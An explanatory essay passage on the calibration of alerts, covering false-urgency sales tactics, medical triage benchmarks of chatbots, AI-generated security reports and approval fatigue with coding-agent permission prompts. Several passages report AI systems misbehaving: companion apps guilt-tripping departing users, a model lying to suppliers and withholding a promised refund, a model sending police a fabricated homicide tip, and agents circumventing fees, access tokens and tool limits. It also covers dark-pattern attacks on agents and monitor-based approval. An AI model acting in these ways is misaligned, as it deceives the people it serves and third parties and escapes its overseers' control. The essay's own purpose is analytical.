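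One of those undertakings requires more than true statements. Emma Sleep may not run a "limited time" sale if substantially similar deals continue after the deadline. Suppose a 40% discount ends on Sunday night and a new 40% discount starts on Monday morning. The timer was accurate, but a customer who waited lost nothing. In the stakes formula, *L*(later) equals *L*(now), so there was no reason to hurry. Under the undertaking, a deadline has to make a real difference to the customer, which is a good test for an agent's deadlines too.

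The CMA opened the case in 2022 and did not go to court until 2024. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide itself whether a company has broken consumer law, and to fine it up to 10% of its global turnover. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), a review of the first 18 months under these powers, reports penalties totalling over £6 million for Gold's Gym, Wayfair and Buy It Direct, and more than £440,000 in compensation for customers. According to *UK competition watchdog fines three companies $8 million for misleading sales claims* (Prickett, 2026), the same fines also covered obscure pricing, so the total is not for false urgency alone.

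Fines like these also change the theory, because a false statement that can cost the sender money is no longer cheap talk. Suppose false timers increase a company's yearly profit by 1% of turnover. A fine of 10% of turnover outweighs that gain on average if the regulator is more than 10% likely to catch the company each year. With 20 investigations opened in a year and a half, most shops probably think their own risk is far lower. They may still avoid false timers because they fear damage to their reputation or simply don't want to break the law.

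EU law already covers some false urgency. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires member states to ban traders, in all circumstances, from trying to rush a customer's decision by falsely stating that a product or offer will be available only for a very limited time. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would keep the existing list of banned practices and add rules on dark patterns.

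The main addition is a general ban on online interfaces designed or run in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" (quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Similar wording already applies to online platforms such as marketplaces, but the new rule would cover every trader with a website or app. A separate blacklist would name designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could extend it without a new law. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026), the ban would include false claims that a product is almost sold out. Such a claim can already be illegal as a misleading statement, but authorities don't have to show that a blacklisted practice was likely to change what customers bought.

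The proposal would allow the Commission to fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. Under the planned timetable, the rules would apply in full by 2030 at the latest.

### AI systems that press and AI systems that yield

Some AI products already have the same incentive to exaggerate as online shops. A companion app, which offers conversation with an artificial friend or partner, may earn more the longer its users stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 conversations on six popular apps in which the user said goodbye. In more than a third of them, the app replied with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something they would miss.

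The researchers then tested manipulative replies to users' goodbyes in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mostly because they made people curious or angry. People did not enjoy the conversation more, and some of the replies made them more inclined to abandon the app. As with the cry-wolf effect, the sender got a response now but risked losing later ones. A company that measures only the length of each session will miss that loss.

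The study shows that a conversational system can find the moment when pressure works best, which a banner on a shop's website can't do. An AI agent could learn to apply pressure at such moments if its training rewards depended on how often people respond. The study doesn't show that AI agents exaggerate alerts, because these apps did not warn of any danger.

Agents can also be targets of false urgency. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks containing dark patterns, 100 of them from real websites. The designs steered leading agents of the time into the outcome the site wanted in over 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible, and neither warnings in the instructions nor separate filtering models reliably solved the problem. The figures combine many kinds of deception and predate the current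 models, so they do not measure how often a countdown timer alone would mislead an agent today.

### When an agent repeats a shop's deadline

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to find a mattress for under $500. The agent finds one at $449, reduced from $499, on a page with a timer that has 14 minutes left. The user is in a meeting when the agent sends a message: "Good mattress at $449, but the offer ends in 14 minutes. Shall I buy it?"

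The agent has now repeated the shop's claim as its own. On the website, the user would have seen the red banner among other red banners and could have discounted it. The agent's message contains no such clues, and it comes from software that is supposed to be on the user's side. It also arrives in the middle of a meeting, through a channel the shop could not have used. If the timer is false, the user may blame the agent and take its next alert about a real deadline less seriously.

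The agent overestimated *p* by treating the deadline as certain, which put the stakes at $50. If it had known that 40% of timers like this one were false, it would have estimated the stakes at $30. If it had known that this shop's timer always restarts, it would have estimated them at $0 and waited until the evening to mention the mattress.

Agents are well placed to check whether a shop's urgency is real. An agent can open the page again in a fresh browser session. If the countdown restarts from the full 60 minutes, it is probably tied to the visit rather than the sale, although a genuine cart reservation can work that way too. The agent can also look up past prices or check whether the page's code generates the stock figure at random. Waiting for the timer to run out is the surest test, but the buyer loses the discount if the deadline is real.

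A company whose agents visit the same shops for thousands of users could also keep records, and would soon know what share of each shop's deadlines had been true. A customer who buys a mattress once a decade can't find this out. Shops would then have a reputation to lose with the agents, and false timers would become less profitable. Shops might respond by showing agents a different page from the one people see.

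When the agent can't verify a deadline, it should attribute the claim to the shop: "The shop says this price ends at 2:15, but I couldn't confirm that. The discount is $50." The user can then decide whether $50 is worth leaving the meeting for. Testers can check for this by adding a false timer to a page and comparing the agent's messages with and without the timer.

Attribution only helps if the agent is working for the user. If the agent's maker earns a commission on each sale, it shares the shop's interest in selling, and the theory of cheap talk also applies to the agent's messages. The agent might repeat every deadline because deadlines increase sales, without inventing any. Users would need to know about the commission to judge how far to trust its messages.

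Regulators have started to address shopping agents. Cochrane points businesses to the UK regulator's guidance on how existing consumer law applies to AI agents, and says that companies providing or using AI remain responsible to consumers. A shop whose sales chatbot invents a deadline should therefore be as responsible as one that puts a false timer on its website. It is harder to say who is responsible when an independent agent repeats the shop's false deadline in good faith.

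According to the law professor Christoph Busch, the EU proposal also contains rules for shopping agents that are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026, in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of experts' comments). Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, are more cautious and leave open whether the proposal would protect people well where AI agents are involved. One difficulty is that the general ban concerns interfaces that deceive consumers. If a false timer misleads only the agent, and the agent then buys a mattress without asking, a court would have to decide whether the shop has deceived a consumer who never saw the page.

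## How well the warnings of AI systems match the stakes today

An agent that repeats a shop's false deadline has trusted someone else's claim about urgency, but AI systems also overstate and understate urgency in their own judgments. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns health advice. A chatbot that tells someone to go to hospital now, or to see a doctor within two days, is choosing a level of urgency, much as the overnight agent does when it chooses between a page and a message. There is less evidence about security warnings, agents that write to strangers and agents that ask permission.

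### ChatGPT Health and the two ends of the scale

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, partly to advise people on how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases between 9 and 11 January. Clinicians had prepared 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers varied each case in 16 ways by changing the patient's race and sex, adding an obstacle to care such as poor insurance, or adding a remark from a friend or relative that played the symptoms up or down. They entered each of the 960 questions in a new conversation and required ChatGPT Health to pick one of four levels of urgency.

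For half of the cases, three physicians had agreed on a single correct level.

| Correct level | Cases | Responses at the correct level |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48% |

Triage errors at the top and bottom of the urgency scale can go in only one direction. For patients who could have stayed at home, 65% of ChatGPT Health's responses recommended more urgent care than necessary, usually by one level, but none sent the patient to the emergency department. For emergencies, 52% of its responses told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department.

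The 52% comes from only four cases, which cover worsening asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health did not under-triage the patient in any of its 128 responses. It did worse when the danger came from how an illness was likely to progress. In one asthma case, it identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but gave this less weight partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It underestimated the harm of waiting, which is *L*(later) in the stakes formula.

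The product also has an alert for people with suicidal thoughts, a "Help is available" banner that links to a US crisis line. The banner never appeared in ten of the 14 versions of such cases that the researchers tested. For one 27-year-old, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none when the message added normal blood test results, which had no bearing on the danger. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. Lowering the banner's threshold would show it to more people, but those at greater risk would still be less likely to see it than those at lesser risk.

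### The same cases in other formats

Newer models did better on the four emergencies, but their scores depended heavily on how they had to answer. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 60 cases, using only the basic variant of each, without the added remarks and obstacles.

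| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Level A, B, C or D, with reasons | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | A single letter | 21% |

All of the under-triaged free-text answers told the patient to see someone that day or within a day or two. A typical answer to the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once and to go to the emergency department if they were high. The graders, which were language models, had to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they recorded "within 24–48 hours". Across all 60 cases, about 60% of free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report. Such conditional advice is often better than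 a single urgency level, but the scoring penalised it.

Models can also understate urgency when they have to choose from fixed options. In a separate experiment on another asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text answers but in none of the 25 where it had to choose a letter. Both Claude models got the case right every time in both formats. An owner who gives an agent a fixed list of urgency levels should therefore compare the levels it picks with its free-text answers.

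Given these results, the 52% is a poor estimate of the share of emergencies ChatGPT Health misses. On the basic variants of the four cases, it under-triaged only one. A physician who reviewed a sample of the newer models' answers disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. Part of the original finding still holds, because all six models often under-triaged the asthma case without measurements, whatever the format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not retest the crisis banner.

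### Chatbots that rate too many cases as urgent

A larger test in March 2026 found errors mostly in the other direction. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 psychiatric cases. The cases were divided equally among four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. For each case, the chatbot received all the relevant facts in one message and chose a level.

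Of the chatbots' 786 errors, 763 overstated the urgency. The chatbots rated 54% of routine cases too urgent, as well as 80% of cases that could wait a week and 48% of cases that could wait a day or two. They rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) too low, always by one level. The pattern was similar when they recommended a next step without being given the four urgency levels.

A "go now" from these chatbots would be less reliable in ordinary use than in the test, where cases that could wait a day or two were as common as emergencies. If such cases were ten times as common as emergencies, then at the same error rates only about one in six "go now" recommendations would go to someone with an emergency, even if the chatbots never said "go now" for anything milder.

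Weilnhammer and colleagues also asked whether the chatbots had misjudged which cases were worse or had set their thresholds too low. The chatbots ranked the cases similarly but differed more in where they drew the lines between levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, as the theory of thresholds predicts. The researchers then worked out a fixed correction for each chatbot, which might count its "within a week" as "routine". The corrections improved accuracy on newly written messages about the same cases, and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies. Nobody has yet shown that the corrections work on new cases.

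The test has some weaknesses. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a psychiatrist checked them. When 50 clinicians rated the cases independently, pairs of clinicians agreed on the level only 63% of the time on average. They disagreed more in the middle of the scale, where the chatbots did worst. The chatbots still erred mostly towards urgency when the researchers scored them against the clinicians' ratings.

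Two other benchmarks found that under-triage was about as common as over-triage, or more common. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems, and *Large language models for late-life depression* covers depression in older people.

| Subject | System | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
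| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Late-life depression | ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| | Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| | Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% |

In both benchmarks, the system with the most under-triage also had the most over-triage. If the systems differed only in their thresholds for treating a case as urgent, those that missed more urgent cases would over-triage less. The weaker systems therefore seem to have been worse at telling urgent cases from others, although the differences in over-triage were small enough to be chance. Even ChatGPT, the best system in the depression benchmark, gave a complete response to only 12 of 30 crisis questions.

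Advice that is too urgent sends people to doctors they don't need. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of earlier tools, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. In one reviewed study, 60% of the users who got overly urgent advice intended to follow it. The review found no reports of serious harm caused by the tools.

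### Systems that alert staff

Some AI systems warn professionals instead of patients. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of triage technology, including programs that use vital signs, medical records and triage notes to predict which emergency patients will become critically ill. Its projections suggest that, per 10,000 visits, such programs could miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients than conventional triage but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms.

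Suppose 5% of the 10,000 patients, or 500, are critically ill. The programs would then catch an extra 2% to 8% of them. Even if the smallest gain came with the largest increase in false alarms, there would be ten extra false alarms for each extra patient caught. That is worthwhile if missing a critically ill patient is more than ten times as bad as escalating a case needlessly, and most doctors would probably agree that it is.

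A program could produce the same trade-off just by lowering the threshold, without being any better at recognising illness, but the review has some evidence that the programs are better. In four studies of adults, they ranked patients by risk more accurately than conventional triage did. Given one patient who became critically ill and one who did not, the programs would give the first a higher risk score about 87% of the time on average. But the projected gains are calculated from published error rates and assumptions about how common critical illness is. Ashour and colleagues judged only one of 14 prediction studies to have a low risk of bias.

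Researchers at NatWest have reported better results for a language model that decides when to stop handling a conversation. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks the bank's customers about suspected fraud and directs them to the right team. A second model watches for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to end the chat, and passes those customers to another channel, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team. In tests with trigger phrases, the second model caught more than 90% of the cases that called for a hand-off, and more than 90% of its hand-offs were correct.

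That is a high positive predictive value, but it may be lower with real customers. If half of the test chats called for a hand-off, the model could reach 90% on both measures while wrongly handing over one in ten of the other chats. At the same error rates, if only one real customer in 100 needed a hand-off, about 8% of the model's hand-offs would be justified. Trigger phrases are also easier to spot than a customer who hides their distress.

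### Security reports to open-source projects

Open-source software projects publish their code and invite anyone to report security flaws. Each report is an alert that a flaw is real, that attackers could do serious damage with it, and that the maintainers should fix it before that happens. Language models have made these reports much easier to write, including reports of flaws that do not exist.

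The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received many of these. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless AI-generated text. Only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. The false ones often looked professional, so a volunteer had to read the code before dismissing them. If each report takes two hours to check and 5% are genuine, volunteers spend 40 hours for each real flaw they find.

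Stenberg ended curl's cash rewards for reporting vulnerabilities at the end of January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* explains that the aim was to remove the incentive to send poor reports. The rewards had given senders a financial reason to exaggerate. The project also publicly criticised and banned people who wasted its time, so sending poor reports carried a risk.

AI tools were already finding real flaws in curl before this. In autumn 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of suspected problems from these tools, and the maintainers fixed about 50. By April 2026, Stenberg said the project was getting fewer worthless reports but a very large number overall, many of them good. Better tools and the end of the rewards may both have contributed to this change, and nobody has separated their effects. The maintainers' workload did not fall, because valid reports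 also take time to check and then need fixes.

### Agents that contact outsiders

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appealed to the FBI over a $2 fee, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which issued a one-second ultimatum, were both released in 2024. Newer models have shown different faults in the vending-machine simulation. Andon Labs, which runs it, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 made more money than any earlier model, partly through dishonesty. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it falsely told suppliers that it bought from no one else. These messages were not panicky, and they served the business. They resemble a shop's false scarcity claims more than a false alarm, and making a model calmer would not prevent them.

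The tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 was also calm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report, in which the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and mentioned seeing "someone matching the description" on a street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The model had seen nobody, and the page didn't describe a suspect.

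The wording was cautious, but the probability that the model had useful information was zero. Police who took the tip seriously would have read "may" as a modest probability, which for a murder could be enough to justify a visit or a phone call. Hedging an alert therefore does not make it calibrated. The choice of a homicide form conveyed more urgency than anything in the text.

The model's instructions did not prohibit sending forms, though they did prohibit logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action. The others were running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, getting around a fee or access token, and using link shorteners to evade limits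 on a web tool. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

This was true of the tip mainly because the police system marked it as spam and nobody investigated it. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The report covers the cases the company had found so far, so it can't show how often agents send false warnings.

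In a controlled study, *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would report misconduct without being asked. They gave the models routine tasks in staged settings that contained evidence of wrongdoing, along with tools to contact outsiders such as regulators. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Models reported much more often when told to act morally, and less often when the tasks were harder or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow.

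The models reported misconduct more often when the researchers added a sentence about morality, even though the evidence was no stronger. The sentence apparently lowered their threshold for reporting. An owner who writes "always do what is right" in an agent's instructions may therefore unintentionally change how readily it contacts a regulator. The study provides less evidence about how often a model would accuse an innocent person, which matters at least as much to the person accused.

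### Permission prompts that people nearly always approve

Coding agents produce a more routine kind of alert when they ask permission to run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier figure, repeated in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such habits to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

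A high approval rate is not enough to show fatigue. If 99% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users have become less careful or that newer models propose fewer bad commands.

Approving requests without reading them can even be sensible. Suppose one command in 10,000 would cause $1,000 of damage. An average request then risks ten cents of damage, while 20 seconds of reading costs 33 cents for a developer paid $60 an hour. But a request to delete a customer database looks much like a request to list some files. If the requests showed their stakes, users could skip the trivial ones and read the rest.

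Users do read some requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. Plans come up less often than other requests, take more effort to undo later and are written in ordinary language. Users may also reject many plans because they prefer a different approach, not because they are worried about safety.

An experiment provides better evidence about attention. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment, without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

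The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with alarm fatigue. Well-founded trust is a less likely explanation, since these commands were dangerous. But fatigue within the session can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the command early on. They may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work, failed to understand the command, or cared little about code that wasn't theirs. Differences between people could also explain part of the decline, if the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

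Users' settings suggest that many find the requests a burden and avoid them, much as a nurse might silence a monitor. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands automatically. Most of those rules allow practically anything.

Anthropic responded by having Claude Code ask users less often. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used an "auto mode", in which a second model checks each action, blocks risky ones and leaves the agent to find another way or ask the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. Anthropic published these figures to justify the change, and they cover only how well auto mode catches dangerous commands.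 The share of harmless commands it blocks is just as important, because a system that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In its earlier post about building auto mode, Anthropic put that share at about 0.4% in real use. At one customer, about 10% of sessions included at least one block.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the experiment is stronger evidence that users often click "approve" without checking the command.

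### Why the warnings go wrong

The psychiatric test gives direct evidence of overconfidence. The chatbots rated their confidence as "high" in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency, so a reader could not have used those ratings to decide which advice to double-check. The false curl reports had a similar fault, since their confident, technical style made them hard work to dismiss. The Philadelphia tip is an exception, because it was worded cautiously and the error was sending it at all.

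Some direct evidence also suggests that the thresholds are badly placed. The corrections that Weilnhammer's team applied improved accuracy, which would not have happened if the chatbots had been unable to rank the cases. The team suggests that the thresholds are too low because training texts contain many stories of mental health getting worse, or because developers have trained chatbots to be cautious after press reports of harm, but it tested neither idea.

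Missing context about base rates is a plausible cause, but this is conjecture. A chatbot usually doesn't know what share of the people who write to it with a given complaint are seriously ill, and an agent in its first week at a company doesn't know how often the disk fills up. The nearest evidence concerns missing facts about the individual case. In the ChatGPT Health test, over-triage of patients who could stay at home fell from 95% to 34% when findings such as normal laboratory results were added. For a sore throat, it fell from 13 of 16 responses to none once the message included a negative test for bacterial infection. None of these studies tested whether a model's advice changes when it is told how common emergencies are.

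There is even less evidence that AI systems raise false alarms because they don't remember earlier ones. The health studies used separate conversations by design, and nobody in the other cases compared the same agent with and without a record of its past alarms. The idea is still plausible, since an agent without such a record can't know that its last three disk warnings were caused by backup files. But memory would have made no difference to the Philadelphia tip, which was false because the model had invented the sighting.

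## Training agents to escalate in proportion to the stakes

An agent can misjudge how likely a problem is, or judge it correctly and then apply the wrong threshold for escalating. Developers have to correct these faults separately. In simple tests, a model learned to weigh the stakes almost perfectly. Getting a model to state accurate probabilities is harder, and some obvious ways of making an agent cautious teach it to misstate them.

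### Hidden thresholds in eight models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured both faults in eight language models from four families. Using records of real human decisions, they had the models predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher.

In each test, the model first read the case and a hint giving the accuracy of a simple rule, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. It made a prediction, then saw that prediction again and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint to find the level at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column of the table follows from their formula, in which the right threshold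 is 1 − 1/*R* if an error is *R* times as bad as an escalation.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold can exceed 100% because the researchers fitted a straight line to the escalation rates and extended it. A threshold that high means the model usually escalated even when the hint was very reliable.

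The prompts did not specify how bad an error was relative to an escalation, so none of the other thresholds is wrong in itself. But an owner who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would go from an agent that treats an error as 11 times as bad as an escalation to one that treats it as twice as bad, and nothing in the models' documentation would warn them. Model size did not predict the threshold either, since the larger model escalated more readily in the Qwen family but less readily in the GPT family.

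To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the hint and found which accuracy, when stated in the hint, had produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but it was 38 percentage points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one involving toxic comments.

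This method is indirect because it assumes that a model treats its own confidence the way it treats a figure someone gives it. Still, the result agrees with the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer's team, in which chatbots reported high confidence in almost every answer.

A fifth task, about whom a self-driving car should save, shows that probability isn't the only thing that affects escalation. The six models tested on it escalated at least 68% of the dilemmas, and the hint made little difference. They may have escalated because of the kind of question. That is reasonable for a moral dilemma, but it would be a problem if a frightening word in a log had the same effect.

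### Teaching a model to weigh costs

The researchers next told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. With that ratio, a model should escalate when the accuracy in the hint is below 75% and act when it is above, so the researchers counted those choices as correct. They also tried letting the models reason for longer before choosing.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
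|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason about them. More reasoning without stated costs improved Qwen's predictions but also made it escalate less, so its choices were no better overall. Writing "mistakes here are very expensive" into an agent's instructions may therefore change little, depending on the model.

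Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. For example, with 91% accuracy and a cost ratio of 8, acting has an expected cost of 8 × 9% = 0.72. Escalating costs 1, so the model should act. The fine-tuned model chose correctly in 98.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the task and the wording. It scored 100% on the film task, which the training had not included, so it had not just memorised answers for particular tasks.

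The researchers then withheld the hint, and the score fell to about 84% on the two tasks they checked. The model still followed the same steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. The invented figure did little harm at extreme cost ratios. If an error costs 50 times as much as escalating, the threshold is 98%, so the model escalates whether it assumes an accuracy of 75% or 85%. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, so the exact figure matters, and the model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

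The training taught the model to calculate with costs but not to estimate its own accuracy. An overnight agent trained the same way could work out that a 30% risk of losing $1,000 an hour justifies paging someone. But it would first need the 30% estimate, and in most deployments no one supplies it.

### Scoring a stated probability

A trainer can reward accurate probabilities directly by having the agent state one and comparing it with what happens. Suppose the agent says that the disk will fill with probability *q*, when the true probability is *p*. The Brier score is the squared difference between *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the disk fills and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. On average, the agent's score is

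*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The agent can't affect *p*(1 − *p*), so it scores best by reporting the true probability, which makes (*q* − *p*)² zero. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. If *p* is 10%, an agent that reports 10% has an average score of 0.09. Reporting 50% to get attention raises the score to 0.25, and reporting 0% to avoid bothering anyone raises it to 0.10.

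Training with the Brier score does little to correct an agent's errors on small probabilities, which is a weakness when emergencies are rare. For the customer records, the stakes were a hundred times higher at a probability of 5% than at 0.05%. But an agent that says 0.05% when the truth is 5% adds only about 0.0025 to its average score, the same as an agent that says 55% when the truth is 50%.

The logarithmic score is also proper and is much stricter here. It penalises the agent by −ln of the probability it gave to what happened, so the penalty is very large if a disaster occurs that the agent called nearly impossible. By this score, saying 0.05% instead of 5% is about 36 times as bad as saying 55% instead of 50%.

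### Why misses shouldn't count extra in the score

A missed emergency usually does more harm than a false alarm, so a trainer may want errors to count more when the problem was real. Suppose they count *w* times as much. The average score becomes

*w* × *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*².

The agent now scores best when *w* × *p*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)*q*, which gives

*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.1 and *w* = 9, this is 0.9/1.8, so the agent learns to say 50% when the true probability is 10%. The exaggeration is greatest, relative to the truth, for unlikely problems:

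| True probability | What the agent learns to say when *w* = 9 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% |

If the threshold for paging already reflects the cost of a miss, this weighting counts that cost twice. If a page costs $150 and prompt action on a problem saves $1,500, the threshold is 10%. An agent trained with *w* = 9 reports 10% when the true probability is about 1.2%, so it will wake the engineer for an expected saving of only $18. The engineer will also find nothing wrong in nine out of ten "50%" alerts, and will learn to discount the agent's numbers.

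Trainers can cause the same distortion by accident. Real emergencies are so rare that a trainer may include each one nine times in the training data to give the agent enough examples. The probabilities the agent learns to state then follow the same formula. The trainer can correct them afterwards by dividing the odds by nine, but has to remember to do so.

The alert threshold should therefore reflect the harm from misses and false alarms, and the score should reward the agent only for reporting the true probability. An owner can then lower the threshold for payroll data or raise it during a holiday without retraining the agent, and the engineer can take "10%" to mean one time in ten.

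Training can safely treat the two kinds of error differently. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a quiz devised by Adam Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *t* is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering makes sense only when one is at least 75% sure. At that setting, the quiz works like an escalation rule with a cost ratio of 4.

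Tan and colleagues prove that a trainer can combine such quizzes for all values of *t*, weighting some more than others, and a model will still score best by stating its true confidence. Some of the resulting rules punish understatement more than equally large overstatement. A model that learned perfectly would state the same probability under all of these rules, but real models make errors, and in the experiments the remaining errors were mostly in the direction the rule punished less. A trainer worried about missed emergencies could use a rule that punishes understatement more to push an agent's remaining errors towards caution, although the experiments tested confidence in answers, not forecasts of emergencies.

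### Rewards for accurate confidence

Most developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training reinforces the behavior that earned a reward. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, so training does not encourage the model to express doubt.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model state its confidence along with its answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward. If a model has a probability *p* of being right and says so, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model does best by giving its best answer and stating its confidence truthfully.

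They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and measured its calibration error, roughly the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts: usual reward | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Facts: with Brier score | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Maths: usual reward | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Maths: with Brier score | 0.10 | 0.25 |

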